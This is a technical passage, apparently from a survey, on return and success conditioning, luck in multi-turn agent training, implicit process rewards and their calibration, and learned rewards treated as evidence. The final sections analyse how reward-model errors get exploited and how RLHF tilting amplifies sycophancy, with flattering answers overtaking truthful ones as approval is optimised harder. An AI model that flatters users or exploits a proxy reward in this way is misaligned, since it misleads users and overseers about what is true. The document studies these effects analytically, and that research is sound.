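The evidence from a more realistic driving simulator was weaker. On routes through an unfamiliar town, the Decision Transformer conditioned on the highest return finished 92.0 per cent of the time, while plain imitation finished 95.3 per cent of the time. The Decision Transformer's rate varied by about seven points between training runs. On a harder set of routes, the same optimistic model scored better than imitation.

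Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that more data would not help. In one of their tasks, the best of three actions always gives a reward of 1, while a riskier one gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contain all three actions equally often, a third of the trajectories that return exactly 1 come from the riskier action. A policy that imitates those trajectories perfectly therefore takes the riskier action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it is trained on. The Decision Transformer reached −0.02 at its best target return, while CQL, a method that learns average returns, reached the maximum of 1.

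They also proved that a model can reliably achieve the outcome requested exactly when conditioning on that outcome leaves the probabilities of the environment's transitions unchanged. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups that carry no information about the environment's chance events, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. A lucky gamble with a return of 1 then gets a label near −2.5. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where an agent received a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer 0.57. Using all 5 million frames instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve the return-conditioned model.

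### What conditioning on real success achieves

The 2048 result cannot be optimism of the kind that crashed the cars, because the outcome there is a real success or failure. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains what conditioning does in that case. A developer records an agent's behavior, keeps the trajectories that succeeded and trains the agent to imitate them. If π₀ is the original policy, exact imitation gives

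π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s),

where Q(s,a) and V(s) are now plain success probabilities under π₀, with and without the choice of action a. This is Levine's rule applied to a real event. There is no reward to exponentiate and no β to choose.

Russo proves that π₊ is the exact solution of a trust-region problem, which means maximising an estimate of improvement subject to a limit on how far the policy moves. Popular training algorithms such as PPO are based on the same idea, but the developer chooses their limits, whereas here the data determine the limit. Distance is measured by the χ² divergence, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over actions drawn from π₀. This measure heavily penalises moving towards rare actions. Under a fixed limit, the most probability that a policy can give to an action of original probability δ shrinks like √δ.

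At each state, three quantities are equal: the relative gain from switching to π₊ for one action, the χ² distance between the policies, and the squared ratio of the standard deviation of success rates across actions to their mean. Russo calls the third "action-influence". Since it cannot be negative, exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, even when outcomes are partly random. In the illustration with exp(r) as a probability, the success rates of 5 and 10 per cent have an action-influence of 0.11, so the overall success rate rises by 11 per cent, from 7.5 to 8.3 per cent.

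When the method fails, it barely changes the policy. In Russo's example, an agent picks equally often between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. After conditioning on success, it picks the better one 50.5 per cent of the time. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, one hundredth of the possible gain. A developer can detect this failure without running the new policy, because the distance between the old and new policies equals the first-order gain.

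This is a good answer to the objection that conditioning on success is reckless, but it applies only to a policy's actions. Successful trajectories contain both good choices and good luck, and Russo notes that an agent that copies them "cannot re-create the luck". If the agent in the illustration also learned to predict outcomes from its successes, it would expect the gamble to succeed 99.96 per cent of the time. Chance also weakens the guarantee for imperfect imitation. Russo bounds the resulting error in the success rate by √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the excess imitation loss and M is the largest ratio between how often successful trajectories visited a state and how often π₊ will. M is 1 when nothing is random. If the agent had to keep acting after its gamble, M would be about 10, because the lucky state appears in 67 per cent of successes and π₊ would reach it 6.7 per cent of the time.

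### Where to set the bar

Many tasks have graded returns, so a developer who wants to condition on success must first define success. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the developer can label each trajectory a success with probability equal to its return. The success rate then equals the average return, and Russo's guarantee applies to it.

Developers more often keep every trajectory whose return is above some threshold, which changes the goal. Russo tests this on a choice among 100 actions. One has an average return of 0.9, and its returns are rarely far from that. The other 99 average 0.5, with returns usually near 0 or 1. The good action starts with a probability of 1 per cent. The table shows how that probability changes in a simplified version of the example, where the other 99 actions all have the same return distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5).

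| Definition of success | Good action succeeds | Each other action succeeds | Good action's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Return above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Return above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

A moderate threshold beats the faithful labels because it separates the actions more sharply. A very high threshold favors actions with volatile outcomes, and average performance falls below where it started. Russo's general formula multiplies how much more the threshold distinguishes between actions by how well its ranking of them correlates with the true one. Keeping only the top few per cent of an agent's attempts carries the same risk of favoring volatility when the agent's tools are unreliable.

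### Tokens and outside responses

None of this affects a model that writes one response and stops, because appending a given token always produces the same text. It can affect agents, because their actions may have random results. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, each with a call to the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the effects of an agent's actions are typically unknown, may be random and may be irreversible. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) lists user responses, tool outputs and environment feedback as places where the deterministic theory no longer holds.

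Tools differ in how random their outputs are. Xiong and colleagues point out that a model's code usually determines what an interpreter returns, whereas a human or another language model can reply to the same message in many ways. Live web search results also vary. Hidden facts have the same effect as chance, because a policy can respond only to what it has seen. In the driving task, the leading car may have had a fixed plan, but the car behind had to treat that plan as random.

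Xiong and colleagues work out what randomness does to Direct Preference Optimization. For an agent that takes H turns, the reward of a full transcript becomes

r = β · Σ log[π*(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h)] + V(s₁) + Σ (V(s_{h+1}) − E[V(s_{h+1})]),

where the first sum runs over all the turns and the second over the outside responses between them. V(s₁) depends only on the prompt and cancels in comparisons. The second sum is luck, the amount by which the outside responses turned out better than expected. It averages zero, but it does not cancel between two transcripts, and DPO has no term for it. With probability at least 0.9 it is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances, so ten equally noisy responses roughly triple the bound for one.

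In the illustration, a lucky gamble has a luck term of +9 and an unlucky one −1. Suppose annotators compare transcripts of the risky and safe actions according to the Bradley–Terry model. They prefer a lucky gamble to the safe transcript 95 per cent of the time and an unlucky one almost never, so the risky action wins 9.6 per cent of comparisons. With unlimited data at β = 1, DPO would learn to choose the risky action 9.6 per cent of the time, about 39 times as often as the best policy does.

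In 2024 Xiong and colleagues avoided the problem by training on mathematics with a code interpreter, where the luck term is zero. Their multi-turn method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on the harder MATH benchmark. They suggested handling random responses by learning V with a separate network and subtracting an estimate of the luck, but left that to future work.

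### What agent training does about it

The most common precaution is to exclude outside text from the training loss. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, Search-R1 masks the tokens that its search engine returns. This keeps the model from learning to expect the results that happened to accompany successful runs. Masking does not correct the choice of actions if the developer has already filtered the runs by exp(r/β). The survey also describes DeepResearcher, in which a separate browsing agent filters web pages before the main agent reads them.

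Learning average values is the direct remedy, but it is harder with agents. *Turn-PPO* (2025) explains that the state grows one token at a time within a response, then jumps by a whole block when a tool or user replies. These jumps make training noisier for a network that predicts value token by token, so the method estimates advantages for whole turns instead.

In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to tutor, write documents and give medical recommendations in conversation with simulated users. They scored each turn with a log-ratio reward whose derivation does not account for randomness in the replies. One version of their method uses these scores only to divide the conversation's actual outcome among its turns. A lucky reply can still shift credit from one turn to another, but the turn rewards always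 add up to the outcome. The method beat both a single shared reward and token-level scores.

*RC-GRPO* (2026) revives return conditioning. It trains tool-calling agents with a marker for high or low reward in the prompt, then uses the high-reward marker at deployment. During training it samples both markers so that the attempts in each group differ enough to learn from. This method is less vulnerable to luck than the Decision Transformer because the agent also practises with real tool calls, where a gamble that usually fails will usually earn a low reward.

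Even with real outcomes, a single final reward judges a long run crudely. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies the opposite of optimism, in which training discourages useful tool calls. In the common multi-turn version of GRPO, every token in a run shares the credit or blame for the final answer, so training discourages a successful search if the model later makes an arithmetic mistake. Total credit for tool calls on a prompt is negative whenever failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. Agents tend to retry after a failed call, which adds calls to runs that end badly. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of calls that executed successfully fell during training, although the model kept using tools about as often.

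The proposed method, TACA, makes three changes. It compares the average reward of runs that used a tool with the average for direct answers to the same prompt, the right comparison when the reward is a utility. It keeps training on tool calls from runs with correct final answers, a form of success conditioning. It also raises the credit of tool calls whenever their average on a prompt is negative, which deliberately tilts training towards using tools. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks was 4.6 points higher than with multi-turn GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points higher for a 3-billion-parameter model. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the smaller model's success rate rose from 56.8 to 67.2 per cent.

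## Process rewards taken from probability ratios

Process rewards can show which steps of a response helped, but labelling the steps takes a lot of work. Math-Shepherd, a common labelling method, has a model finish the solution several times from each step and counts the correct answers. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, labelling one solution takes 80 extra generations. In December 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed training a model only on whether whole responses are correct, then computing step rewards from its token probabilities.

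Their outcome reward is the implicit reward, β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π is the trained model. Both models write one token at a time, so this is a sum with one term for each token. The running total after t tokens is

q_t = β · Σ log[π(y_i | prefix)/π_ref(y_i | prefix)], with i running from 1 to t.

A step's process reward is how much the step changes this total. If the trained model gives a step's tokens three times the probability that the reference model does, the step earns β · log 3.

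### The identity and its proof

Yuan and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 states that the running total is the soft value of the prefix:

q_t = β · log E_ref[exp(r̂/β) | prefix].

Here r̂ is the implicit reward of the finished response, and the average is over the reference model's continuations.

To prove it, write a response as a prefix u followed by a continuation c. Then exp(r̂/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response, which splits into two factors:

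exp(r̂/β) = π(u)/π_ref(u) · π(c|u)/π_ref(c|u).

The first factor is the same for every continuation. The second has an average of

Σ_c π_ref(c|u) · π(c|u)/π_ref(c|u) = Σ_c π(c|u) = 1.

The average of exp(r̂/β) is therefore π(u)/π_ref(u), and q_t is β times the logarithm of this ratio. Yuan and colleagues reach the same result by induction backwards from the last token. For an empty prefix, the identity reduces to the constraint that exp(r̂/β) averages 1 on every prompt.

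Their Proposition 3.2 states that the soft value lies between the average and the highest reward of the continuations. For a fixed reward, it approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β goes to zero. The second limit holds because the soft value is at least r_max + β · log p, where r_max is the highest reward and p is the total probability of the continuations that receive it. As β goes to zero, so does β · log p.

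Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between these bounds could be more accurate than Math-Shepherd's labels. One version of those labels marks a step as good if any continuation succeeds, which overestimates the step's value. The other uses the fraction of continuations that succeed, which they say underestimates it, because a weak model rarely solves hard problems. But that fraction is an unbiased estimate of the weak model's own success rate, and is too low only as an estimate of what a better model could do.

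Once the two models are fixed, a developer cannot use β to move the soft value between its bounds, the average and the maximum. The implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, so changing β multiplies all three by the same factor. The soft value approaches the average or the maximum only if the reward stays fixed and a separate model is trained for each β.

### An average of exponentials

The identity computes the running total by averaging exponentials and then taking a logarithm, and the result can be far from the average reward. The running total is therefore not, in the ordinary sense, the "exact expectation of outcome reward" that Yuan and colleagues conclude it represents.

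Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model completes a prefix correctly with probability p. The expected reward is p, while the soft value is

V = β · log[1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1)].

The table gives illustrative values, including Yuan and colleagues' β = 0.05.

| Chance of success from the prefix | Expected reward | Soft value, β = 1 | Soft value, β = 0.05 |
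|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

At β = 0.05, a prefix that fails 99 times in 100 has a soft value of 0.77. Soft values still rank prefixes correctly, because they rise with the probability of success. But a process reward is the difference between two soft values, and these differences can rank steps incorrectly. A step that raises the probability of success from one in a million to 1 per cent earns 0.46. A step that raises it from 1 to 90 per cent earns only 0.22, although it adds 89 times as much to the success rate.

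The figures make more sense on a logarithmic scale. Suppose exp(r/β) is the true probability that a finished response succeeds. Averaging it over continuations then gives a prefix's probability of success, exp(V/β), which is exactly 0.01 for the second prefix in the table and 0.90 for the third. A step's reward is β · log(p_after/p_before), or β times the logarithm of the factor by which the step multiplied the probability of success. A step that raises this probability from 1 to 90 per cent has a reward of β · log 90.

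A 0/1 reward with a small β comes close to this if we subtract 1 from it. At β = 0.05, a value of 0.77 becomes (0.77 − 1)/0.05 = −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01. At β = 1, the same conversion turns a 1 per cent chance into 37 per cent.

Step rewards also avoid the unknown constant β · log Z(x) that affects implicit rewards for whole responses. If the trained model is the tilted distribution for some reward, its running total is the soft value of the prefix minus the soft value of the prompt. The soft value of the prompt is this constant, so it cancels when we subtract one running total from the next.

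### Values for a policy that will steer

Soft values have a good defence even when the reward is a utility. By the variational identity, the soft value of a prefix is the best score any policy can get from there, where the score is the reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. From the prefix with a 1 per cent chance of success, the best policy at β = 0.05 steers so strongly towards correct continuations that it fails only about twice in ten million attempts. Its penalty is 0.05 · log 100, or 0.23, which leaves a score of 0.77. So 0.77 is the right value of this prefix for a policy that will steer optimally from then on.

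This defence holds only if the tilted policy for the same reward, reference model and β writes the rest of the response. The policy's tokens must also determine the outcome, because soft values are too high when outcomes are partly random.

A search program that lets the reference model finish each partial solution does not meet the first condition. Suppose it can replace the 1 per cent prefix with the 90 per cent one by using computation worth 0.3 in reward. The exchange is worthwhile because it raises the expected reward by 0.89, but a program that used soft values would calculate a gain of only 0.22 and reject it. A policy in the middle of training falls between these cases, because it chooses continuations better than the reference model does but not yet optimally.

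### Why the identity is not evidence

The proof of Proposition 3.1 uses only the fact that a model's probabilities sum to one. The identity therefore holds for any two language models with the same vocabulary, however they were trained, as long as the reference model gives some probability to everything the other can write. For example, a model fine-tuned to write like a pirate also yields exact soft values for every prefix, and these values measure how pirate-like the text is going to be. The identity holds even if the two models are identical, in which case every score is zero.

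*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference in log-probability between two separately developed base models, Llama and Gemma, as a reward, and looks for the tokens that this reward favours most and least. These tokens show the same split between words of agency (roughly, getting ahead) and words of communion (getting along) that appears in reward models built on the two base models. A log-ratio can therefore carry information about values even if nobody trained it to measure them.

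Proposition 3.1 guarantees that prefix scores are consistent with the scores of finished responses. Whether either kind of score tracks correctness depends on what the model learned, so it has to be tested on data.

### Which ratio gives log-odds

Yuan and colleagues trained one of their models by fitting a sigmoid of the implicit reward to correctness labels, which treats the log-ratio as log-odds. But if π is the reference model conditioned on success, then by Bayes' rule a token's log-ratio to the reference model is log(p_after/p_before), the change in the log-probability of success from before the token to after it.

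To get a change in log-odds, one must divide by the reference model conditioned on failure:

log[P(token | success)/P(token | failure)] = logit(p_after) − logit(p_before).

For the step from 1 to 90 per cent, the first ratio is 90 and the second is 891.

*OPPO* (2026) uses the second formula to assign credit to tokens. It starts with the prompt's log-odds of success and adds one term per token. The sigmoid of the running total is the success probability at that point, and each token's credit is the change it makes in that probability. Over a whole response, the credits add up to the outcome minus the initial chance of success, as they should. The method has to approximate the two conditional distributions because they can't be observed directly.

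*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) explains why the approximation can fail. Some methods take the ratio of a model's token probabilities after it has seen a text labelled "correct" to its probabilities after a text labelled "incorrect". This ratio may not equal a change in the odds of success, because a prompt containing the word "correct" does not necessarily make the model write as it does in its successful attempts, and two separately prompted distributions are not necessarily conditionals of a single joint distribution.

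### Picking the best solution

Yuan and colleagues trained their reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Three language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each wrote 4, 16 or 64 candidate solutions per problem. Each reward model scored every step and selected the candidate whose lowest step score was highest. The table gives accuracy averaged over the nine combinations of language model and number of candidates. KTO is a training method for single responses labelled good or bad.

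| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own log-probabilities, with no reward training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same data | 47.8% |
| Best of six existing open reward models | 49.1% |
| Implicit reward, trained with KTO | 45.7% |
| Implicit reward, trained with a sigmoid on single labels | 48.4% |
| Implicit reward, trained with NCA | 49.4% |
| Implicit reward, trained with DPO | 50.4% |

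Math-Shepherd needed about 39 times as much computation as the version trained on single labels. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further gain, though Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels are noisy and that a better training algorithm might make use of them.

The untrained model in the first row weakens the results as evidence about soft values, because it matched the weakest trained version without any training on correctness. Yuan and colleagues also found that they could drop the reference model from the score without losing accuracy. They explain that this is the same as using a uniform reference model, whose log-probability is constant. But it is constant per token, so the total for a 50-token step is five times that for a 10-token step, and the totals cancel only between steps of equal length. The success of the simplified score suggests that the ranking depended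 partly on how fluent or typical each step looked.

A more direct test is whether the trained model can solve the problems itself. If it were the reference model updated towards correct answers, it would solve more of them than the reference model does.

| Model writing the solutions | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reference model | 45.2% |
| After training with KTO | 46.6% |
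| After training with NCA | 35.6% |
| After training with a sigmoid on single labels | 28.6% |
| After training with DPO | 25.8% |

The model that worked best as a scorer was the worst at solving problems. Solving accuracy gives information about the reward because the trained model's chance of a correct answer equals the reference model's chance times the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's correct answers. If the accuracies are close to what random sampling would give, exp(r̂/β) for the DPO version averaged higher over the reference model's wrong answers (about 1.35) than over its correct ones (about 0.57).

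This is compatible with good rankings, because a few rare, very high-scoring responses can dominate an average of exponentials. Most correct solutions can outscore most wrong ones even when the trained model puts much of its probability on odd text that the reference model almost never writes. Those responses never appear among the candidates in a ranking test, but they contribute to every soft value.

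### Training on the scores

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. Its system, PRIME, is unrelated to the verifier benchmark of the same name. The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one model. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a verifier checks the answers. PRIME then trains the reward model on the verifier's verdicts, and trains the policy on both those verdicts and the reward model's token-level log-ratios.

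A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 28.8 per cent on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. PRIME raised this to 41.0 per cent after 240 steps, while training on the verdicts alone raised it to 36.9. PRIME needed 40 per cent as many steps to reach the same training reward. Both runs used the same data, verifier and learning algorithm, so the comparison isolates the effect of the log-ratio rewards well.

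The reward model needed constant updating. At the start it was identical to the reference model, so it gave every token a reward of zero. It still led to better results than a reward model that Cui and colleagues had trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions. When they froze the second model, its accuracy at telling correct solutions from wrong ones fell steadily as the policy changed.

Another of their experiments bears on the claim of an exact expectation. A good estimate of expected reward makes a useful baseline, which training subtracts from the outcome to reduce noise. Using the running total as a baseline gave an average score of 36.6 per cent, hardly better than the 36.0 per cent with no baseline. Adding the log-ratios of the remaining tokens to the outcome as rewards instead gave 37.8 per cent.

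Using implicit process rewards as rewards subtracts the same baseline as using them as values, because the log-ratios of the remaining tokens add up to the score of the whole response minus the running total. The only difference is that the first method also adds the learned score of the whole response. Cui and colleagues conclude that the first method works better, but its extra 1.2 points, if they are more than noise, came from that score.

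The defence of soft values also cannot explain PRIME's success. Cui and colleagues set the policy's KL penalty to zero, so they are not training it toward the tilted distribution, in which a prefix that the reference model completes correctly 1 per cent of the time has a soft value of 0.77. With no penalty, an optimal policy would get the full reward of 1 from any prefix that has a correct continuation.

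### Scores that fit the whole but not the parts

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only the sum of the log-ratios over a finished response, whereas process rewards use the individual terms. Many ways of dividing the sum among the tokens fit the same outcome labels.

For example, suppose a correct solution has two steps, each with a reference probability of 0.1. One trained model raises the first step's probability to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged, while another does the reverse. Both make the solution nine times as likely, so they give it the same total score, but one assigns all the credit to the first step and the other assigns it all to the second. Knowing the score of every possible response would remove this ambiguity, because the identity would then fix each prefix score. Much of the ambiguity can remain when the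 training set has only a handful of solutions per problem.

In practice, the model fills the gap with whatever patterns it picks up. According to Gao and colleagues, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin et al., 2024) found that implicit rewards generalise worse than ordinary reward models when the data change, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2025) traced this to a heavier reliance on superficial token-level cues. *Se-DPO* (2026) adds that a large log-ratio may only reflect the reference model's uncertainty about the next token, because that uncertainty makes the ratio more sensitive to small changes in the trained model.

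*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) compares methods using the same preference data and starting models. Nikulkov's own method is an ordinary reward model that is also trained to predict the final score at every token. This additional training uses a squared error, which is minimized by predicting the plain average of the final score rather than the soft value. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred response in a pair after reading both responses in full or only the first half of each.

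| Starting model | Ordinary, full | Implicit, full | Nikulkov, full | Ordinary, half | Implicit, half | Nikulkov, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.9% | 78.2% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 84.4% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 79.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.5% | 82.6% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

Implicit rewards scored half-finished responses far better than ordinary reward models, which had not been trained to score them. But implicit rewards were less accurate on full responses and improved little with model size. On RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, the implicit version scored higher than the ordinary one at 0.6 billion parameters (35.5 against 22.4) but much lower at 32 billion (52.0 against 73.4).

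Nikulkov also checked whether the intermediate scores were expectations. If they were, the remaining error could not be predicted from the score. The two were correlated, so the scores are only approximately expectations. They approximate an average of preference scores, not a success probability, so two prefixes with the same average score can have different chances of beating a given reference answer.

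### Training each prefix on eventual success

Gao and colleagues address the mismatch by training on the quantity that they later use. They take a response whose outcome is known and label every prefix with that outcome. A prefix of a correct solution gets the label 1 even if it contains a mistake that the model later repaired. The label is often wrong about whether the steps are sound, but it is a valid sample of eventual success, just as one coin toss is a valid sample of the coin's bias.

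A test in *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how often soundness and success differ. A language model judged each step of solutions to 500 MATH problems without seeing whether the final answer was right. It marked 6.6 per cent of the steps in correct solutions as wrong and 51.5 per cent of the steps in incorrect solutions as right. Yu and colleagues also point out that a positive log-ratio can mean more confidence in a wrong path, so their method interprets the sign according to the outcome. A token with a positive log-ratio earns a reward in a successful response and a penalty in a failed one, and the reverse holds for a token with a negative log-ratio.

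Gao and colleagues tested error detection on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The table gives F1 scores, which again combine the accuracies on solutions with and without errors.

| Starting model | Implicit reward, outcome labels | Implicit reward, DPO | Trained on every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
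| Llama3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 30.0 | 31.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.6 |

On ProcessBench, the new method did best throughout, but its advantage shrank from more than 11 points on the smallest model to about 3 on the largest. On picking the best of several solutions, it scored 28.1 per cent against the original method's 25.1 on the smallest model, and 46.8 against 46.7 on the largest. ProcessBench solutions have a different format from the training data, while the candidate solutions came from the same model that wrote that data. The larger gains on ProcessBench fit the diagnosis that the original method learned quirks of format.

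Better scores also helped in training. On Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO with verdicts alone reached an average of 14.5 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the original implicit rewards lowered this to 13.3 per cent, while adding the new ones instead raised it to 16.3 per cent.

The resulting scores are still not probabilities, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. Their loss includes a margin m, which rewards the model for pushing successes above m and failures below −m. For a prefix with success probability p, the loss is smallest at the score v that solves

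p · [1 − σ(v − m)] = (1 − p) · σ(v + m).

With the paper's margin of m = 5, a prefix that succeeds 60 per cent of the time should get a sigmoid of 0.987, and one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time should get 0.013. Removing the margin would fix this distortion, but it lowered the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 37.0.

They also train on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions to each problem. On a problem the model solves 10 per cent of the time, this makes the odds of success look nine times as high as they are.

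Finally, they divide the running total by the number of tokens to stop scores from growing with length. The average score over prefixes of any given length sampled from the reference model still cannot exceed zero, because the logarithm of a ratio that averages 1 averages at most 0. If every prefix on an easy problem had a 90 per cent chance of success, the calibrated log-odds would all be 2.2, and no pair of models could produce these values as scores.

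Scores for single tokens are weaker still. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 candidate next tokens, completed the solution once from each, and found a correlation of 0.02 between the change in score and the outcome. Even a perfect score would show a low correlation here, since one token rarely decides the outcome. The score of the whole prefix predicted outcomes better. Its AUC was 0.64, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a 64% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure.

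Models trained on human or carefully built step labels are still much better at finding errors than models trained without step labels. In Nikulkov's comparison on ProcessBench, the best method without step labels had an average F1 of 44.9, and Yuan and colleagues' models had 43.2 and 42.8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model of similar size trained on step labels, had 73.5. Two other models trained on step labels scored below 30, so the quality of the labels also matters.

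### Overestimated success

Process reward models with step labels also have calibration problems. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines the success probability of a partial solution as the chance that a given language model will finish it correctly, and reports that state-of-the-art process reward models often overestimate this chance. Implicit models underestimate it on easy problems, where normalisation keeps their sigmoids too low.

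Some overestimation comes from how developers label the steps. If a step counts as good when any of eight continuations succeeds, a step with a 10 per cent chance of success gets a positive label 57 per cent of the time, and a model that predicts these labels perfectly will output 0.57 for it.

Miscalibration that preserves the order of the scores does no harm when a developer only wants to rank candidates, but it matters when the developer uses the scores to decide how much computation to spend. Suppose a developer wants a 99 per cent chance of at least one correct solution, and the score puts each attempt's probability of success at 0.9. If that is accurate, two attempts are enough. If the true probability is 0.5, two attempts give only a 75 per cent chance, and the developer needs seven.

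The size of the error also depends on which model will finish the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the two causes. If a reward model gives a prefix the score s after training on continuations by model 1, and model 2 now finishes the solutions, then

s − p₂ = (s − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true chances of success from that prefix. The first bracket is the reward model's own error, and the second comes from the change of solver. In tests with a reward model built on InternVL3-8B, which handles both images and text, overestimation was greater on MathVision, a set of problems unlike the training data.

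Better training of the reward model can remove only the first error. If a strong solver succeeds from a prefix 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 40 per cent, a score perfectly calibrated for the strong solver is twice as high as it should be for the weak one. During reinforcement learning, the old scores usually become too low because the policy improves.

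## A learned reward as faulty evidence

A process reward can target the intended event, success, but overestimate its probability. A learned reward can also predict the wrong event accurately, for example when it predicts what annotators will approve but the developer wants responses that are true. Bayes' rule corrects neither fault, because it takes the prior and the likelihood as given.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

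The Bayesian view splits alignment into two tasks, which Korbak and colleagues consider a major advantage. Modelling means choosing a target distribution, and inference means trying to sample from it. The choice of target does not depend on the method of inference, since a developer can approximate the same tilted distribution by training the model or by filtering its outputs. Either task can fail while the other succeeds. The target may not capture what people want, or the model may fail to match it.

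This separation helps with diagnosis. If a trained model flatters its users, the developer can sample from the reference model, weight the samples by exp(r/β) and see whether the flattery is already in the target. If it is, a better optimiser will only make the flattery more reliable. In practice the tasks are less separate, because a frozen reward model can lose accuracy as the policy changes, as it did for Cui and colleagues.

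Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they took the reward model as given, although it is only a proxy that the language model can exploit during training. In two studies they cite, annotators agreed with each other 68 and 72 per cent of the time, so it is doubtful that there is a single correct reward to learn. They also say that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β and does not yet explain why average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

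The tilted distribution can explain part of that pattern. If rewards under the reference model are normal with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s · √(2 · KL). The lack of guidance on β is the more serious gap, because β determines how much harm an error in the reward can do.

### How errors grow

If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, tilting makes the response's weight exp(0.5/β) times what it should be. At β = 1 this factor is 1.6, and at β = 0.1 it is 148.

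A reward model's errors can distort training even when they average zero. Suppose that a prompt has many equally good responses, and that the reward model overrates half of them by 0.5 and underrates the rest by 0.5. At β = 0.1, the tilted model is about 22,000 times as likely to produce an overrated response as an underrated one. If the errors are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and independent of quality, the tilted model's responses are overrated by 2.5 on average, or five standard deviations. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the responses that training selects.

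### "Approved" and "good"

A reward can also do harm even when it captures annotators' approval exactly. Suppose a reference model gives truthful answers 10 per cent of the time, flattering ones 5 per cent and other answers 85 per cent. Annotators approve 80 per cent of the truthful answers, 95 per cent of the flattering ones and 10 per cent of the others. The reward is the exact log-probability of approval, so tilting the reference model at β = 1 conditions on one approval, and tilting it at β = 0.1 conditions on ten independent approvals.

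| Favourable verdicts | Truthful | Flattering | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 1 | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| 2 | 54% | 38% | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| 20 | 6% | 94% | 0% |

Every row gives a correct posterior. The early verdicts help because they remove answers that are neither truthful nor flattering. After that, each verdict multiplies the odds of flattery against truth by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. More verdicts give better evidence that an answer is the kind annotators approve of, but the developer cares about whether it is truthful.

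Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this kind of shift. Let g be 1 if a response has some unwanted trait and 0 otherwise. Tilting changes the frequency of the trait by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

where Cov is the covariance over the reference model's responses. For a yes-or-no trait with original frequency p, this equals p · (1−p) · (m₁ − m₀)/Z(x), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over responses with and without the trait. With one verdict in the example, m₁ is 0.95, m₀ is 0.174 and Z is 0.2125. The formula gives an increase of 17 percentage points, from 5 to 22 per cent.

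Because the formula compares averages of exponentials, tilting can make a trait more common even if responses with that trait have a lower average reward. Suppose half of a model's responses correct the user and always score 0.5. The other half agree with the user's mistake, and score 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.1. At β = 1, tilting reduces agreement from 50 to 42 per cent, but at β = 0.1, it raises agreement to 94 per cent.

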